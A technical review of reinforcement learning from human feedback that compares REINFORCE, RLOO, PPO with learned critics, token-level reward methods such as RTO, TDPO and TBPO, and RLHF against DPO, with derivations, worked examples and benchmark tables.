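∇J = E[ R(x, y) ∇ log π(y|x) ]

This is the REINFORCE gradient. To estimate it, one samples a response, scores it, and changes the policy to make that response more probable in proportion to its return. The return itself depends on the policy through the KL term, but this adds only −β E[∇ log π(y|x)], which is zero. The reason is that probabilities always sum to one:

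E[ ∇ log π(y|x) ] = Σ_y ∇π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0

The same fact means that subtracting a baseline b from the return does not change the average gradient, provided that b does not depend on the sampled response. Baselines matter a lot in practice because, if every return is positive, plain REINFORCE makes every sampled response more probable, and good responses gain on bad ones only over many samples. With a baseline, responses that score below it immediately become less probable.

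In their one-sample version, Ahmadian and colleagues use the average return over training so far as the baseline. This takes no account of the fact that some prompts are harder than others. Their preferred method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), samples k responses to the same prompt and compares each with the average of the rest:

(1/k) Σᵢ [ R(x, yᵢ) − (1/(k−1)) Σ_{j≠i} R(x, yⱼ) ] ∇ log π(yᵢ|x)

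Take four responses with returns of 5, 2, −1 and −1.

| Response | Return | Mean of the other three | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| D | −1 | 2 | −3 |

The update makes A much more probable, B slightly more probable, and C and D less probable. Leaving a response out of its own baseline keeps the baseline independent of that response, but including it does little harm. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) shows that subtracting the mean of all k returns only multiplies every advantage by (k − 1)/k. Here the mean is 1.25 and the advantages become 3.75, 0.75, −2.25 and −2.25, three quarters of the values in the table.

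Venkatraman and colleagues also note that the leave-one-out baseline equals, on average, the value of the prompt. RLOO therefore estimates only one of the values that PPO's critic predicts, the value before the first token.

With two samples per prompt, the RLOO gradient resembles the DPO gradient because both contain the factor ∇ log π(y₁|x) − ∇ log π(y₂|x). RLOO multiplies this factor by half the difference in returns, while DPO weights it by how badly the implicit reward ranks the pair. RLOO also differs in sampling new pairs from the current policy.

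### One action still updates every token

The phrase "one action" may suggest that REINFORCE adjusts a response as a block. It can't, because the policy has no probability for a response apart from those of its tokens. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so

∇ log π(y|x) = Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ|sₜ)

and the one-action gradient for a response with advantage A is

Σₜ A ∇ log π(yₜ|sₜ)

The token-level gradient is the same sum with Aₜ in place of A. In the shop example, a baseline of 0.4 gives all five tokens an advantage of 0.6 under the one-action view. PPO's advantage estimates for the same tokens at λ = 1 are 0.6, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1.

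With λ = 1 and no clipping, the two approaches give the same gradient when averaged over many fresh samples, so the unit of action affects only how noisy the gradient is. The critic's prediction V(sₜ) depends only on the text before token t. Given that text, E[∇ log π(yₜ|sₜ)] is zero, so subtracting V(sₜ) doesn't change the average gradient. For the same reason, the KL penalties on earlier tokens, which only the one-action return includes, don't change it either.

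This agreement can fail in two cases. If the samples come from an older version of the policy, the update needs importance ratios, and the ratio for a response differs from the ratio for a token. If λ is below 1 and the critic is imperfect, bootstrapping changes the average gradient. The dispute over the unit of action is therefore largely about whether a critic removes enough noise to justify its extra computation and its errors.

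### The tests of 2024

Ahmadian and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, and trained both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues. They used GPT-4 instead of human judges on 1,000 test prompts. It compared the models' summaries with reference summaries, and their dialogue replies with the replies that people had preferred in the dataset.

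They varied λ in PPO with the Llama model and found that the reward rose steadily as λ went from 0 to 0.5, 0.95 and 1. Clipping affected the loss less than 5 per cent of the time on average, and training went slightly better without it. It is unsurprising that clipping had so little effect, because they took only two gradient steps on each batch of responses, so the policy had little chance to move away from the one that generated them.

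Ahmadian and colleagues conclude from their win rates that REINFORCE-style training beats PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 percentage points. The table also gives the average length of the Llama models' replies.

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia (%) | Dialogue, Pythia (%) | Dialogue, Llama (%) | Length, Llama (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 | 61 |
| RLOO, two samples | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 | 59 |
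| REINFORCE, one sample | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 | 47 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 | 39 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 | 17 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 | 104 |

The 20.3-point lead over PPO comes from "vanilla policy gradient", which is PPO with λ = 1 and without clipping or importance ratios. Its smallest lead in the table is 2.8 points, slightly below the 3.2 in the paper's summary. This method still treats each token as an action and trains a critic to supply the baseline. Most of the improvement over PPO therefore came from dropping bootstrapping and clipping, which a token-level learner can also do.

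The fairest test of the unit of action compares vanilla policy gradient with one-sample REINFORCE. REINFORCE's win rate is higher by 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points. With 1,000 prompts, each win rate has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so these results are close to a tie. A tie still favours the bandit view, because REINFORCE doesn't need a critic, but it doesn't show that treating tokens as actions does harm.

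RLOO with four samples beats PPO by 10.3 points on summaries and by 14.5 and 32.1 on the two dialogue tests. It also beats DPO, by 11.3 points on summaries and by 4.7 and 2.2 on dialogue, but it has the benefit of several responses per prompt. REINFORCE with one sample beats DPO on summaries but loses to it on both dialogue tests, by 1.1 and 6.6 points.

Differences in reply length make the largest gaps in win rate harder to interpret. PPO's replies from the Llama model averaged only 17 tokens. Asked why it hurts to stretch too hard, the PPO model replied with one sentence about muscle soreness or injury, while the RLOO model added an explanation and some advice. The five policy-gradient runs with Llama rank in the same order by win rate as by length. A judge that favours longer answers would produce this pattern, and so would a PPO run that had gone wrong. Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge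 that they did not check GPT-4's verdicts against human ones.

### Critics in long reasoning

The replies in these tests averaged at most about a hundred tokens. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, and a program can often check the answer. Their developers have largely followed the advice to drop the critic. Many use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares each response with the average of its group, much as RLOO does. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) lists several recent reasoning and agentic systems that have no value network.

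Critics (learned value models) may help in long reasoning, though. A solution may contain forty good steps and one fatal error, and a single advantage for the whole response penalises every step equally. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue that critic-free methods oversimplify text generation by treating it as a contextual bandit, and that this could limit what models learn.

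Ordinary PPO does badly on such tasks, but *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) traces the failure to how developers train the critic. They usually start it as a copy of the reward model, which has learned to score text only at the end marker and tends to give lower scores to less complete text. The copied critic's predictions therefore rise as the response gets longer, whatever it contains. Almost every residual is positive, and the earliest tokens are credited with the most of them. PPO then favours early tokens regardless of merit, and responses shrink until the model barely reasons.

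Low values of λ make the problem worse. If λ is 0.95, the final reward has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, in the target for a token 100 steps earlier, so a critic trained on such targets learns mostly from its own predictions.

Yuan and colleagues made two changes to PPO: they trained the critic in advance on the outcomes of responses from a fixed policy, and they set λ = 1 for the critic's targets while keeping a lower λ for the policy. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), Qwen2.5-32B solved 5.6 per cent with plain PPO, 35.8 per cent with GRPO and 41.9 per cent with the modified PPO. With more room for reasoning, the modified PPO beat GRPO by 48.8 to 38.9 per cent, though the two were about level on science questions and programming problems.

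Their test of λ contradicts the 2024 result. Using λ = 0.99 for the policy gave 41.9 per cent on AIME, compared with 29.4 per cent for λ = 1. Once the critic is accurate enough, a little bootstrapping can evidently help more than its bias hurts, at least when training time is limited.

*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) later extended the recipe and raised the AIME score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to 60 per cent, against 50 per cent for DAPO, a strong critic-free method. Without advance training of the critic, the score fell to 11 per cent. But VAPO combined seven changes, some unrelated to the critic. One of these, an extra loss that imitates correct answers, was worth about six points, so the critic doesn't account for the whole lead over DAPO.

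Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, SAO, samples one response per prompt and relies on a critic trained extensively beforehand. They compared SAO with GRPO, using the same rule for discarding stale tokens and the same number of responses per batch for both. SAO scored 97.3 per cent on AIME 2025 against 93.5 for GRPO, and 29.8 against 27.0 on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repair. When they replaced the critic with a REINFORCE-style baseline, a running average of each prompt's last eight rewards, performance fell well short of SAO's. Developers have since used SAO to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

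SAO's success depends on a closed-source pretrained critic, which others cannot easily copy. *Li2SAO* (2026) describes a lighter reproduction without that critic. It did worse than GRPO on single-turn reasoning but better on tasks with many turns.

### Can developers train a reliable critic?

Alibaba's Qwen team leaves PPO out of the analysis in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) because they found it "inherently difficult (if not impossible)" to devise general and scalable ways of obtaining reliable value models. They mention this only briefly, while explaining notation, and give no experiment to support it, but they do have experience training large models.

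Shan and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence. They trained critics with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters to predict how often a fixed 8-billion-parameter model would solve a problem from a given point. Larger critics were hardly more accurate than small ones, and results varied sharply between random seeds. They suggest that the task is too hard for a network that must produce a number in one pass, since judging whether a partial solution will succeed may take as much work as finishing it.

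Their remedy is a critic that writes out its reasoning before giving a score. It was more accurate at every size and improved as it grew. Training with it on mathematics gave an average score of 51.9 per cent, compared with 50.4 for the repaired PPO of Yuan and colleagues, 50.2 for GRPO and 49.9 for RLOO. The ordinary critic thus brought almost no benefit in this test, and the reasoning critic used about 2.1 times as much computation per step as standard PPO.

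Other papers blame the instability on training methods instead. *Unlocking the Critic* calls it an artefact of optimisation. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, found that ordinary critics often predict rewards outside the possible range, such as values above 1 when the reward can only be 0 or 1. Restricting the predictions to that range stabilised a run that had been failing. With this and other changes, their method sampled one response per prompt and matched or beat a baseline that sampled 16, on models of up to 30 billion parameters. *S3AC* (2026) similarly reports that a 35-billion-parameter model maintained its performance when trained with a critic, while performance under the critic-free comparison methods declined after early gains.

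A critic can also use information that the policy must not see. Venkatraman and colleagues gave their critic the solved grid while the policy worked through a Sudoku, and this produced their largest improvement over an ordinary critic. They kept λ = 1 throughout, so the critic could help only by reducing noise. On a task of predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, an ordinary critic did slightly worse than the group average, but a critic that could read the other responses in the group did better than both.

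Much of the disagreement may result from differences in how many responses each update uses. Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Averaging over a larger batch reduces noise but not bias, so they expected critics to help most with small batches. In mathematics, the best PPO variant led by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16 responses, but GRPO matched or beat every PPO variant at 1,024. On longer tasks in a computer terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048. PPO matched one of GRPO's terminal results with about a quarter of the computing time, but GRPO needed less computing time at the largest batch size.

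The critics in these runs were also given hidden information such as reference answers, so an ordinary critic might have done worse. The pattern still fits the 2024 results. Ahmadian and colleagues used batches of 512 and 2,048 short responses, so there was probably little noise for a critic to remove.

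## The view that each token needs its own reward

A critic has to work out from one final score how much each token contributed. Other researchers would instead give every token its own reward. Zhong and colleagues make the fullest case for this. They argue that PPO is an algorithm for problems with many steps, yet in RLHF it usually gets a single learned reward, on the last token. Developers already spread the KL penalty over the whole response, so treating the learned reward differently seems inconsistent.

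Reinforcement learning researchers call a reward that arrives only at the end sparse, and one that arrives at every step dense. Sparse rewards are usually harder to learn from. According to *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (2026), token rewards should give the learner more information per sampled response, so training should converge faster and need less data.

### A search with and without token rewards

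Zhong and colleagues turn this intuition into a theorem (Proposition 3.2). They imagine an ideal language model, π*, that gives better responses higher probabilities. The reward for a token is log π*(aₜ|sₜ), and the reward for a response is the sum of its token rewards, log π*(y|x). The theorem concerns how many attempts a learner that doesn't know π* needs to find the best response. The learner proposes one response at a time, and after each attempt it sees either the total reward or the reward for each token.

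The number of attempts the learner needs depends on the vocabulary size A, the response length H, and a quantity ξ that describes how strongly the ideal model π* favours its best response. The model must give that response a probability of at least A^(−ξ), so a small ξ means that the probability is fairly high. According to the theorem, the learner needs A^H attempts if it receives only the total reward for each response, and A^min(ξ+1, H) if it receives a reward for each token.

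With A = 2, H = 3 and ξ = 1, these numbers are 8 and 4. If the two tokens are 0 and 1, the best response might be 000, with a probability of 0.5. Adding a token to a text never makes it more probable, so the learner can rule out every response that begins with a text whose probability is below 0.5.

| Response tried | Probability of the text after each token | Responses ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0.2, then lower | All four that begin with 1 |
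| 010 | 0.8, 0.2, then lower | Both that begin with 01 |
| 001 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 | 001 |
| 000 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | None, as this is the best response |

A learner that sees only the total reward for 111 gets no information about 110, and in the worst case it has to try every response. The gap between A^H and A^(ξ+1) grows quickly with response length. For twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, with ξ = 1, A^H is about 10^94 and A^(ξ+1) is 2.5 billion.

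However, the formula for token rewards gives too low a limit for longer responses. Suppose again that there are two tokens and H = 5, and that the texts 0, 00, 000, 0000 and 00000 have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. An unlucky learner goes wrong at the first token on its first attempt, at the second token on its second attempt, and so on. It needs five attempts to rule out the alternatives, but the formula allows only four. The proof doesn't account for the fact that mistakes can occur at every length. At any one length, at most A^ξ texts can have a probability of A^(−ξ) or more, and each can continue in A ways, so there are at most H · A^(ξ+1) possibilities to check across all H lengths. In the larger example, the limit rises from 2.5 billion to 50 billion. This is still tiny compared with 10^94, so the argument holds.

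### What the theorem assumes

A bigger problem is that the learner observes the true token rewards. Under π*, the probability that the first token is 0 is the total probability of all responses that begin with 0. The reward for the first token therefore already depends on everything that might follow, so anyone able to supply it would already have solved credit assignment.

Token rewards that are zero until the last token help the learner no more than a single reward equal to their total. Token rewards help by giving early information about how a response is likely to turn out. Human comparisons of finished responses don't provide this information directly, since they determine token rewards only up to shaping.

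The theorem is also about how quickly the two learners find the best response, since both eventually find the same one. It assumes that they start with no knowledge, whereas an RLHF policy starts from a model that already writes sensible answers, and its network can apply what it learns from one response to others.

More detailed labels might supply some of the missing information. In *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) replaced comparisons with minimal edits. An annotator, in practice the language model Claude 2, changed only the parts of a response that needed improvement, so the changes showed which tokens were at fault. They used the edits to train a reward model that scores every token, then trained LLaMA-7B with PPO on these scores.

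Claude, acting as judge, preferred the resulting model to a reference model 51.6 per cent of the time, compared with 46.5 per cent for standard PPO. But a model trained on the same edits with one score per response was preferred 51.2 per cent of the time, and the margin of error was 1.8 points. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from the better data. Token rewards may still have shortened training, since PPO took two hours with them instead of four, but the slower run also used the original data.

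### Reinforced Token Optimization

Zhong and colleagues get their token rewards from ordinary preference pairs. Their method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), starts by training a DPO model, π_DPO. The current policy then writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the DPO model and the reference policy each give a probability for every token. The logarithm of the ratio between the two becomes part of the token's reward:

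β₁ log( π_DPO(aₜ|sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ|sₜ) ) − β₂ log( π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ|sₜ) ), plus β₃ r(x, y) if aₜ is the last token

The second term is the usual KL penalty. The score r(x, y) comes from a small reward model that evaluates the whole response. Zhong and colleagues added it to prevent extremely long or short answers. PPO updates the policy with these rewards, and the cycle repeats.

In the two-token language from earlier, standard PPO gets no learned reward for its first token. A perfectly trained DPO model would score an initial A at 0.470 and an initial B at −0.916, so the policy gets feedback on its first token immediately.

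The DPO scores also change what PPO is trying to achieve. Without the small reward model, the closed form for the best policy gives

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · ( π_DPO(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )^(β₁/β₂)

If β₁ and β₂ were equal, this would be the DPO model, and PPO could only reproduce it. Zhong and colleagues set β₁ to 0.05 and β₂ to 0.01, so the exponent is 5. RTO therefore trains the policy to exaggerate the changes DPO made, and the small reward model also influences the result.

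RTO was tested on Llama-3-8B with UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard use a language model as judge. Their length-controlled and style-controlled scores correct for judges' tendency to favour wordy answers.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | Arena-Hard, style-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard, raw (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 13.22 | 8.58 | 9.2 | 8.9 |
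| DPO | 17.40 | 12.23 | 13.2 | 13.8 |
| Token-level DPO | 20.13 | 11.97 | 13.2 | 12.3 |
| SimPO | 25.46 | 20.20 | 14.5 | 15.2 |
| PPO | 19.47 | 12.89 | 16.2 | 15.6 |
| RTO | 27.00 | 22.45 | 20.3 | 21.4 |

RTO beat PPO by 7.5 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and by 4.1 on style-controlled Arena-Hard. SimPO, a variant of DPO that scores whole responses by their average log-probability and uses no reference policy, came within 1.5 points of RTO on AlpacaEval 2 but was 5.8 behind on Arena-Hard. When Zhong and colleagues trained on fractions of the data, RTO matched PPO's AlpacaEval 2 performance with about an eighth of the data. RTO kept improving with more data, while PPO levelled off early.

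### Where RTO's advantage comes from

RTO and PPO differed in more than the timing of the reward. PPO used one reward model with 8 billion parameters, while RTO combined the DPO model's scores with a separate reward model of 1 billion parameters, so the two methods rewarded somewhat different responses. Combining two sources of reward can also make it harder for a policy to exploit the errors of either.

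Further runs separate these effects. In the first three rows below, a response's total reward stays the same and only its distribution across tokens changes. In the last row, Zhong and colleagues subtracted the DPO model's total from the final token's reward, so the total was just the small reward model's score and the DPO scores served only as shaping.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard, style-controlled (%) |
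|---|---|---|
| At every token (RTO) | 27.00 | 20.3 |
| At the end of each sentence | 23.77 | 19.0 |
| At the last token only | 21.09 | 13.1 |
| At every token, DPO scores as shaping only | 27.52 | 19.2 |

Timing alone therefore added 5.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.2 on Arena-Hard. Shaping cannot change which policy is best, yet the shaping-only version did about as well as RTO. This is good evidence that dense rewards helped PPO to learn and that the altered objective contributed little. The exact control for the shaping version would have been a run that used only the small reward model's score, given on the last token, but the benchmark table does not include one.

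How widely the result applies depends on how well PPO handles a delayed score. Both PPO and RTO used λ = 0.95 and a critic that started as a copy of a reward model, and Yuan and colleagues trace PPO's collapse in long reasoning to similar choices. With λ = 1, fresh samples and no clipping, shaping would only change the baseline that PPO subtracts, and the average gradient would stay the same. Dense rewards may partly make up for weaknesses that developers could fix in other ways.

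PPO was a weak baseline in a second test, on summaries by Pythia-2.8B. GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's summaries to the supervised model's in only 41 of 100 cases, so PPO training had apparently made the model worse. RTO won 67 per cent of its comparisons with each of these two models.

### The risk of dividing a noisy score

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that finer rewards are not always better. Preference labels are noisy and apply to whole responses, so dividing them among single tokens can amplify the errors. They suggest assigning rewards to sentences first, because people tend to judge a claim, a refusal or a tone rather than a word fragment.

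Their method replaces each sentence with several variants and records how the reward model's score changes. It uses these changes to divide the score among the sentences, and a small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. In training runs with Gemma-2-9B, a version that refined only token rewards was more prone to early instability at aggressive settings, while a version that worked only with sentences stayed comparatively stable.

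Stability did not translate directly into better answers. A GPT-4o-mini judge preferred the full method to the sentence-only version by 54.5 to 35.4 per cent, but to the token-only version by only about 49 to 42 per cent. RTO's results also favour the token as the unit, since rewards at every token beat rewards at the end of each sentence. However, Chen and colleagues did not include RTO among their baselines, so the two approaches have not yet been compared in the same test.

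### Token-level DPO

RTO keeps reinforcement learning and changes its reward, while other researchers have changed the DPO loss. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt with token-level DPO (TDPO), which they proposed in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* at about the same time as RTO. They had noticed that DPO moved the model away from the reference policy much faster on rejected responses than on chosen ones, and they wanted to control this at each token.

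For every partial text s, TDPO looks for the next-token probabilities that maximise

E[ A_ref(s, a) ] − β · KL( π(·|s) ‖ π_ref(·|s) )

where A_ref is the advantage of a token if the reference policy writes the rest of the response. This is a less ambitious goal than the RLHF optimum, in which the improved policy also writes the later tokens. In the two-token language, the best first step under TDPO's objective is to choose A with a probability of 0.776, whereas the RLHF optimum is 0.8.

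The total reward of a response equals the sum of its advantages plus the value of the prompt, by the same telescoping sum as before. The Bradley–Terry model can therefore use summed advantages in place of rewards. Solving the objective for the advantage gives

A_ref(s, a) = β log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) + β · KL( π_ref(·|s) ‖ π*(·|s) )

The first term is the token's implicit reward, as in DPO. The second is new. It is a forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference policy's tokens and becomes large if the trained policy almost abandons tokens that the reference policy often uses. Let D(y) be the sum of these divergences along a response, and u the difference in implicit rewards that appears in the DPO loss. The TDPO loss is then

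−E[ log σ( u − α · [ β D(y_l) − β D(y_w) ] ) ]

The derivation implies α = 1. But in that form the loss also falls when the model drifts further from the reference policy on chosen responses. Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend a second version, which treats D(y_w) as a constant when calculating the gradient and usually sets α to 0.5. This version loses the exact link with the preference model but makes training more stable.

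On Anthropic's dialogue data, Pythia-2.8B reached 67.3 per cent accuracy with the second version of TDPO, compared with 59.4 per cent with DPO. Its answers were also more varied, with an entropy of 4.9 compared with 3.2. Later comparisons have been less favourable. In Zhong and colleagues' table, TDPO beats DPO on one of four measures, ties on another and loses on two. *TGDPO* (2025) reports that TDPO's performance is very close to DPO's.

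One likely reason is that TDPO still gives every token the same weight, as *GAW-PO* (2026) points out. Newer methods try to estimate which tokens should get more weight. TIS-DPO derives weights from the gap between two models, one biased towards good responses and the other towards bad ones. *TGDPO* takes token rewards from a model that has already been through preference training, and its results depend heavily on which model is used. In one set of runs, it scored 13.8 on Arena-Hard with rewards from a DPO model and 25.3 with rewards from a SimPO model, while TDPO scored 11.7.

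Fixed token weights may also go out of date. *Se-DPO* (2026) learns its weights during training, and in one run only about a third of the tokens that ranked in the top fifth for credit early on still ranked there at the end.

### Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, argue that TDPO and TIS-DPO are not fully token-level methods. Both still fit a Bradley–Terry model of whole responses and merely distribute its signal over the tokens. Their own method, Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization (TBPO), defines a preference at each position t:

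P(token t of y_w preferred to token t of y_l) = σ( S(sₜʷ, aₜʷ) − S(sₜˡ, aₜˡ) )

Here sₜʷ and sₜˡ are the texts of the two responses before position t, and aₜʷ and aₜˡ are the next tokens. The score S is the Q-value under the reference policy in one version, TBPO-Q, and the advantage in the other, TBPO-A. The target policy is the same as TDPO's.

The two tokens usually follow different texts, so the terms that depend only on the preceding text don't cancel as they do in DPO. TBPO corrects for this with a factor wₜ. In TBPO-Q, wₜ compares the partition functions of the two texts, which a small added network estimates. If the chosen response was already ahead before position t, the correction gives the next token less credit for the final preference. TBPO-A uses a difference between KL divergences instead.

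To construct the loss, let ρₜʷ and ρₜˡ be the ratios between trained-policy and reference probability for the two tokens, and define

Rₜ = ( wₜ · ρₜˡ / ρₜʷ )^β

Rₜ is the model's estimate of the odds against the chosen response's token. The loss compares these odds with those in the data through a convex function h, and averages over positions:

L = E[ (1/T) Σₜ ( h′(Rₜ) Rₜ − h(Rₜ) − h′(1/Rₜ) ) ]

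T is the length of the shorter response. With a suitable h, each term becomes DPO's logistic loss, up to a constant factor, with one comparison per position instead of one per pair of responses.

Because no one has labelled these positions, Nguyen and colleagues learn from ordinary labels by assuming that the probability of one response beating another is the product of its probabilities of winning at each position. A single label can then train all positions, with the chosen response's token treated as the winner at each one.

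This assumption is hard to reconcile with a labeller having to choose one of two responses. Suppose two responses of ten tokens are equally good at every position. Each then has a probability of 0.5^10, or about 0.001, of being preferred, so the two probabilities add up to about 0.002 instead of one. Rescaling them to add up to one would solve the problem, but the result is σ applied to the sum of the score differences, which is again a Bradley–Terry model of the whole response (up to position T). Nguyen and colleagues themselves describe TBPO as a surrogate derived from whole-response preferences.

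Matching tokens by position is also somewhat arbitrary. Suppose the chosen answer to "Is the shop open?" is "No sorry closed today" and the rejected answer is "Not today". TBPO compares "No" with "Not", "sorry" with "today", and "closed" with the end marker. It then stops, so the last word and end marker of the chosen answer don't affect the loss. DPO uses every token of both answers.

TBPO did well in tests despite these difficulties. The scores below are averages over six benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, truthfulness and mathematics. BPO is a whole-response method that uses the same family of losses as TBPO.

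| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.30 | 66.24 | 1 h 52 min |
| BPO | 58.29 | 65.72 | Not reported |
| TDPO | 58.41 | 67.91 | 2 h 29 min |
| TIS-DPO | 59.66 | 66.82 | 5 h 40 min |
| TBPO-Q | 60.95 | 70.38 | 2 h 52 min |
| TBPO-A | 60.73 | 70.50 | 2 h 38 min |

The gain over DPO was about 1.5 points for Mistral and 4 for Llama. Setting wₜ to 1 throughout reduced the Llama average to 68.37, so the correction accounts for about half of Llama's gain. The experiments used a different h from the one that gives the logistic loss, and it keeps pushing on pairs the model already ranks correctly. But the shape of the loss probably doesn't explain the results by itself, because BPO did worse than DPO on both models.

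Nguyen and colleagues also swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 10 per cent of the training pairs. The Llama averages fell by about three points, to 67.5 for TBPO-Q and 67.6 for TBPO-A, both slightly below TDPO's score with clean labels. They did not train DPO or TDPO on the same noisy labels, so it is unclear whether token-level losses are more sensitive to labelling errors, as would follow from Chen and colleagues' argument.

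## The view that fitting a reward differs from fitting a policy

Token-level methods such as TBPO try to give each token better feedback. Other researchers trace the difference between RLHF and DPO to an earlier step, when a network first learns from the preference pairs. RLHF uses the pairs to fit a reward model, which gives a finished response one score, while DPO uses them to fit a policy, which has to choose every token. On this view, the unit of action matters because it determines what each network has to learn, and how PPO updates tokens matters little.

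### One score or a choice at every token

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, describe DPO's target with a recursion. Let s be the text so far, a the next token, and s′ the text with a added. Then

q*(s, a) = r(x, y) if a ends the response

q*(s, a) = β log E[ exp( q*(s′, a′)/β ) ] otherwise

where the average is over the tokens a′ that the reference policy might write next. This is the soft Q-function from the token-level derivation of DPO without the term β log π_ref, so the best policy multiplies exp(q*/β) by the reference probability instead.

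People's preferences enter the recursion only at the last token. Every earlier value is an average over the reference policy's possible continuations, so it depends on both the reward and the probabilities the reference policy assigns to those continuations.

In the two-token language, for example, exp(reward) is 6 for AA, 2 for AB and 1 for the other two responses, so q* for an initial A is log 4, or 1.386. If the reference policy chose a second A after an initial A only 10 per cent of the time instead of half the time, the four rewards would stay the same and a reward model would not need to change. But q* for the initial A would fall to log(0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 2), or 0.875, and the best probability of starting with A would fall from 0.8 to about 0.71.

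DPO's network has to compute the reward for a whole response from next-token probabilities, which must sum to one at every step, while a reward model doesn't have to predict how an unfinished text continues. Shi and colleagues conclude that a policy is less likely than a reward model of the same size to be able to represent its target.

### A theorem for matching classes

A harder target does not necessarily lead to a worse result. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that RLHF and DPO have the same solution if the reward and policy classes match, meaning that the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions.

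The proof is short if one leaves out the reference policy and sets β to 1. Any policy π can serve as a reward model that gives a response the score log π(y|x). Suppose the reward model can represent exactly the scores that some policy in the class would give. Fitting the reward and fitting the policy are then the same search, over the same functions and with the same Bradley–Terry loss. If the search ends at the policy π̂, the fitted reward is log π̂(y|x). Reinforcement learning on this reward, with a bonus for the policy's entropy in place of the KL penalty, maximises

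E[ log π̂(y|x) − log π(y|x) ] = −KL( π(·|x) ‖ π̂(·|x) )

where the average is over responses from π. The maximum is zero, and only π̂ attains it. RLHF has therefore gone to the trouble of training a reward model and sampling responses, only to arrive at the policy that direct fitting would have found. Swamy and colleagues prove the same for DPO with a reference policy, on the further assumption that the policy class contains the optimum.

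The theorem holds for any number of preference pairs. But when several policies fit the data equally well, it guarantees only that both methods have the same set of solutions, so two training runs could still reach different solutions.

Information theory also suggests that fitting a reward model first should give no advantage. A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs it learned from, and sampling new responses from the policy adds none. Yet developers of leading models have generally kept the two-stage method, and most comparisons favour it. Swamy and colleagues tried to find which assumption behind these arguments fails.

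### Summaries from the same checkpoint, data and optimiser

Comparisons of RLHF with DPO usually set PPO against the DPO loss, which changes the optimiser along with everything else. Swamy and colleagues used the DPO loss in both cases and changed only the training pairs. Their experiments used Pythia models and the TL;DR summarisation task.

In the offline runs, the policy learned from the original human comparisons. In the online runs, Swamy and colleagues first trained a reward model on those comparisons, starting from the same supervised checkpoint with a single linear layer added. The policy then wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new preference pair for DPO. The offline and online runs used the same number of gradient steps and the same other settings. Swamy and colleagues repeated each run with three random seeds and used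 GPT-4o as the judge.

Online training clearly outperformed offline DPO. When Swamy and colleagues repeated the comparison on smaller and smaller fractions of the data, its lead in win rate stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points. A round of online training also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, without more human labels. They had spent a lot of effort tuning offline DPO, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the gap.

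Both methods updated the policy with the same whole-response loss, and neither used PPO, a critic or token-level advantages. PPO's treatment of tokens therefore can't explain the gap between them.

### Five explanations that fall short

Swamy and colleagues considered five explanations and found evidence against each, or at least against each as a full account.

| Explanation | Evidence against it |
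|---|---|
| Samples from the current policy are valuable in themselves | The reward model that labels them learned only from the original pairs |
| Offline methods fail to stay near the reference policy | Both methods used the same regulariser, and in earlier work an explicit KL penalty did not fully close the gap |
| Online training is an easier optimisation problem | The optimiser was the same, and nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate |
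| Reward models can learn from more varied data than policies can | With training data from a single model, a further online round still improved the DPO policy |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses | They do, but they are also more accurate on familiar ones, which needs explaining too |

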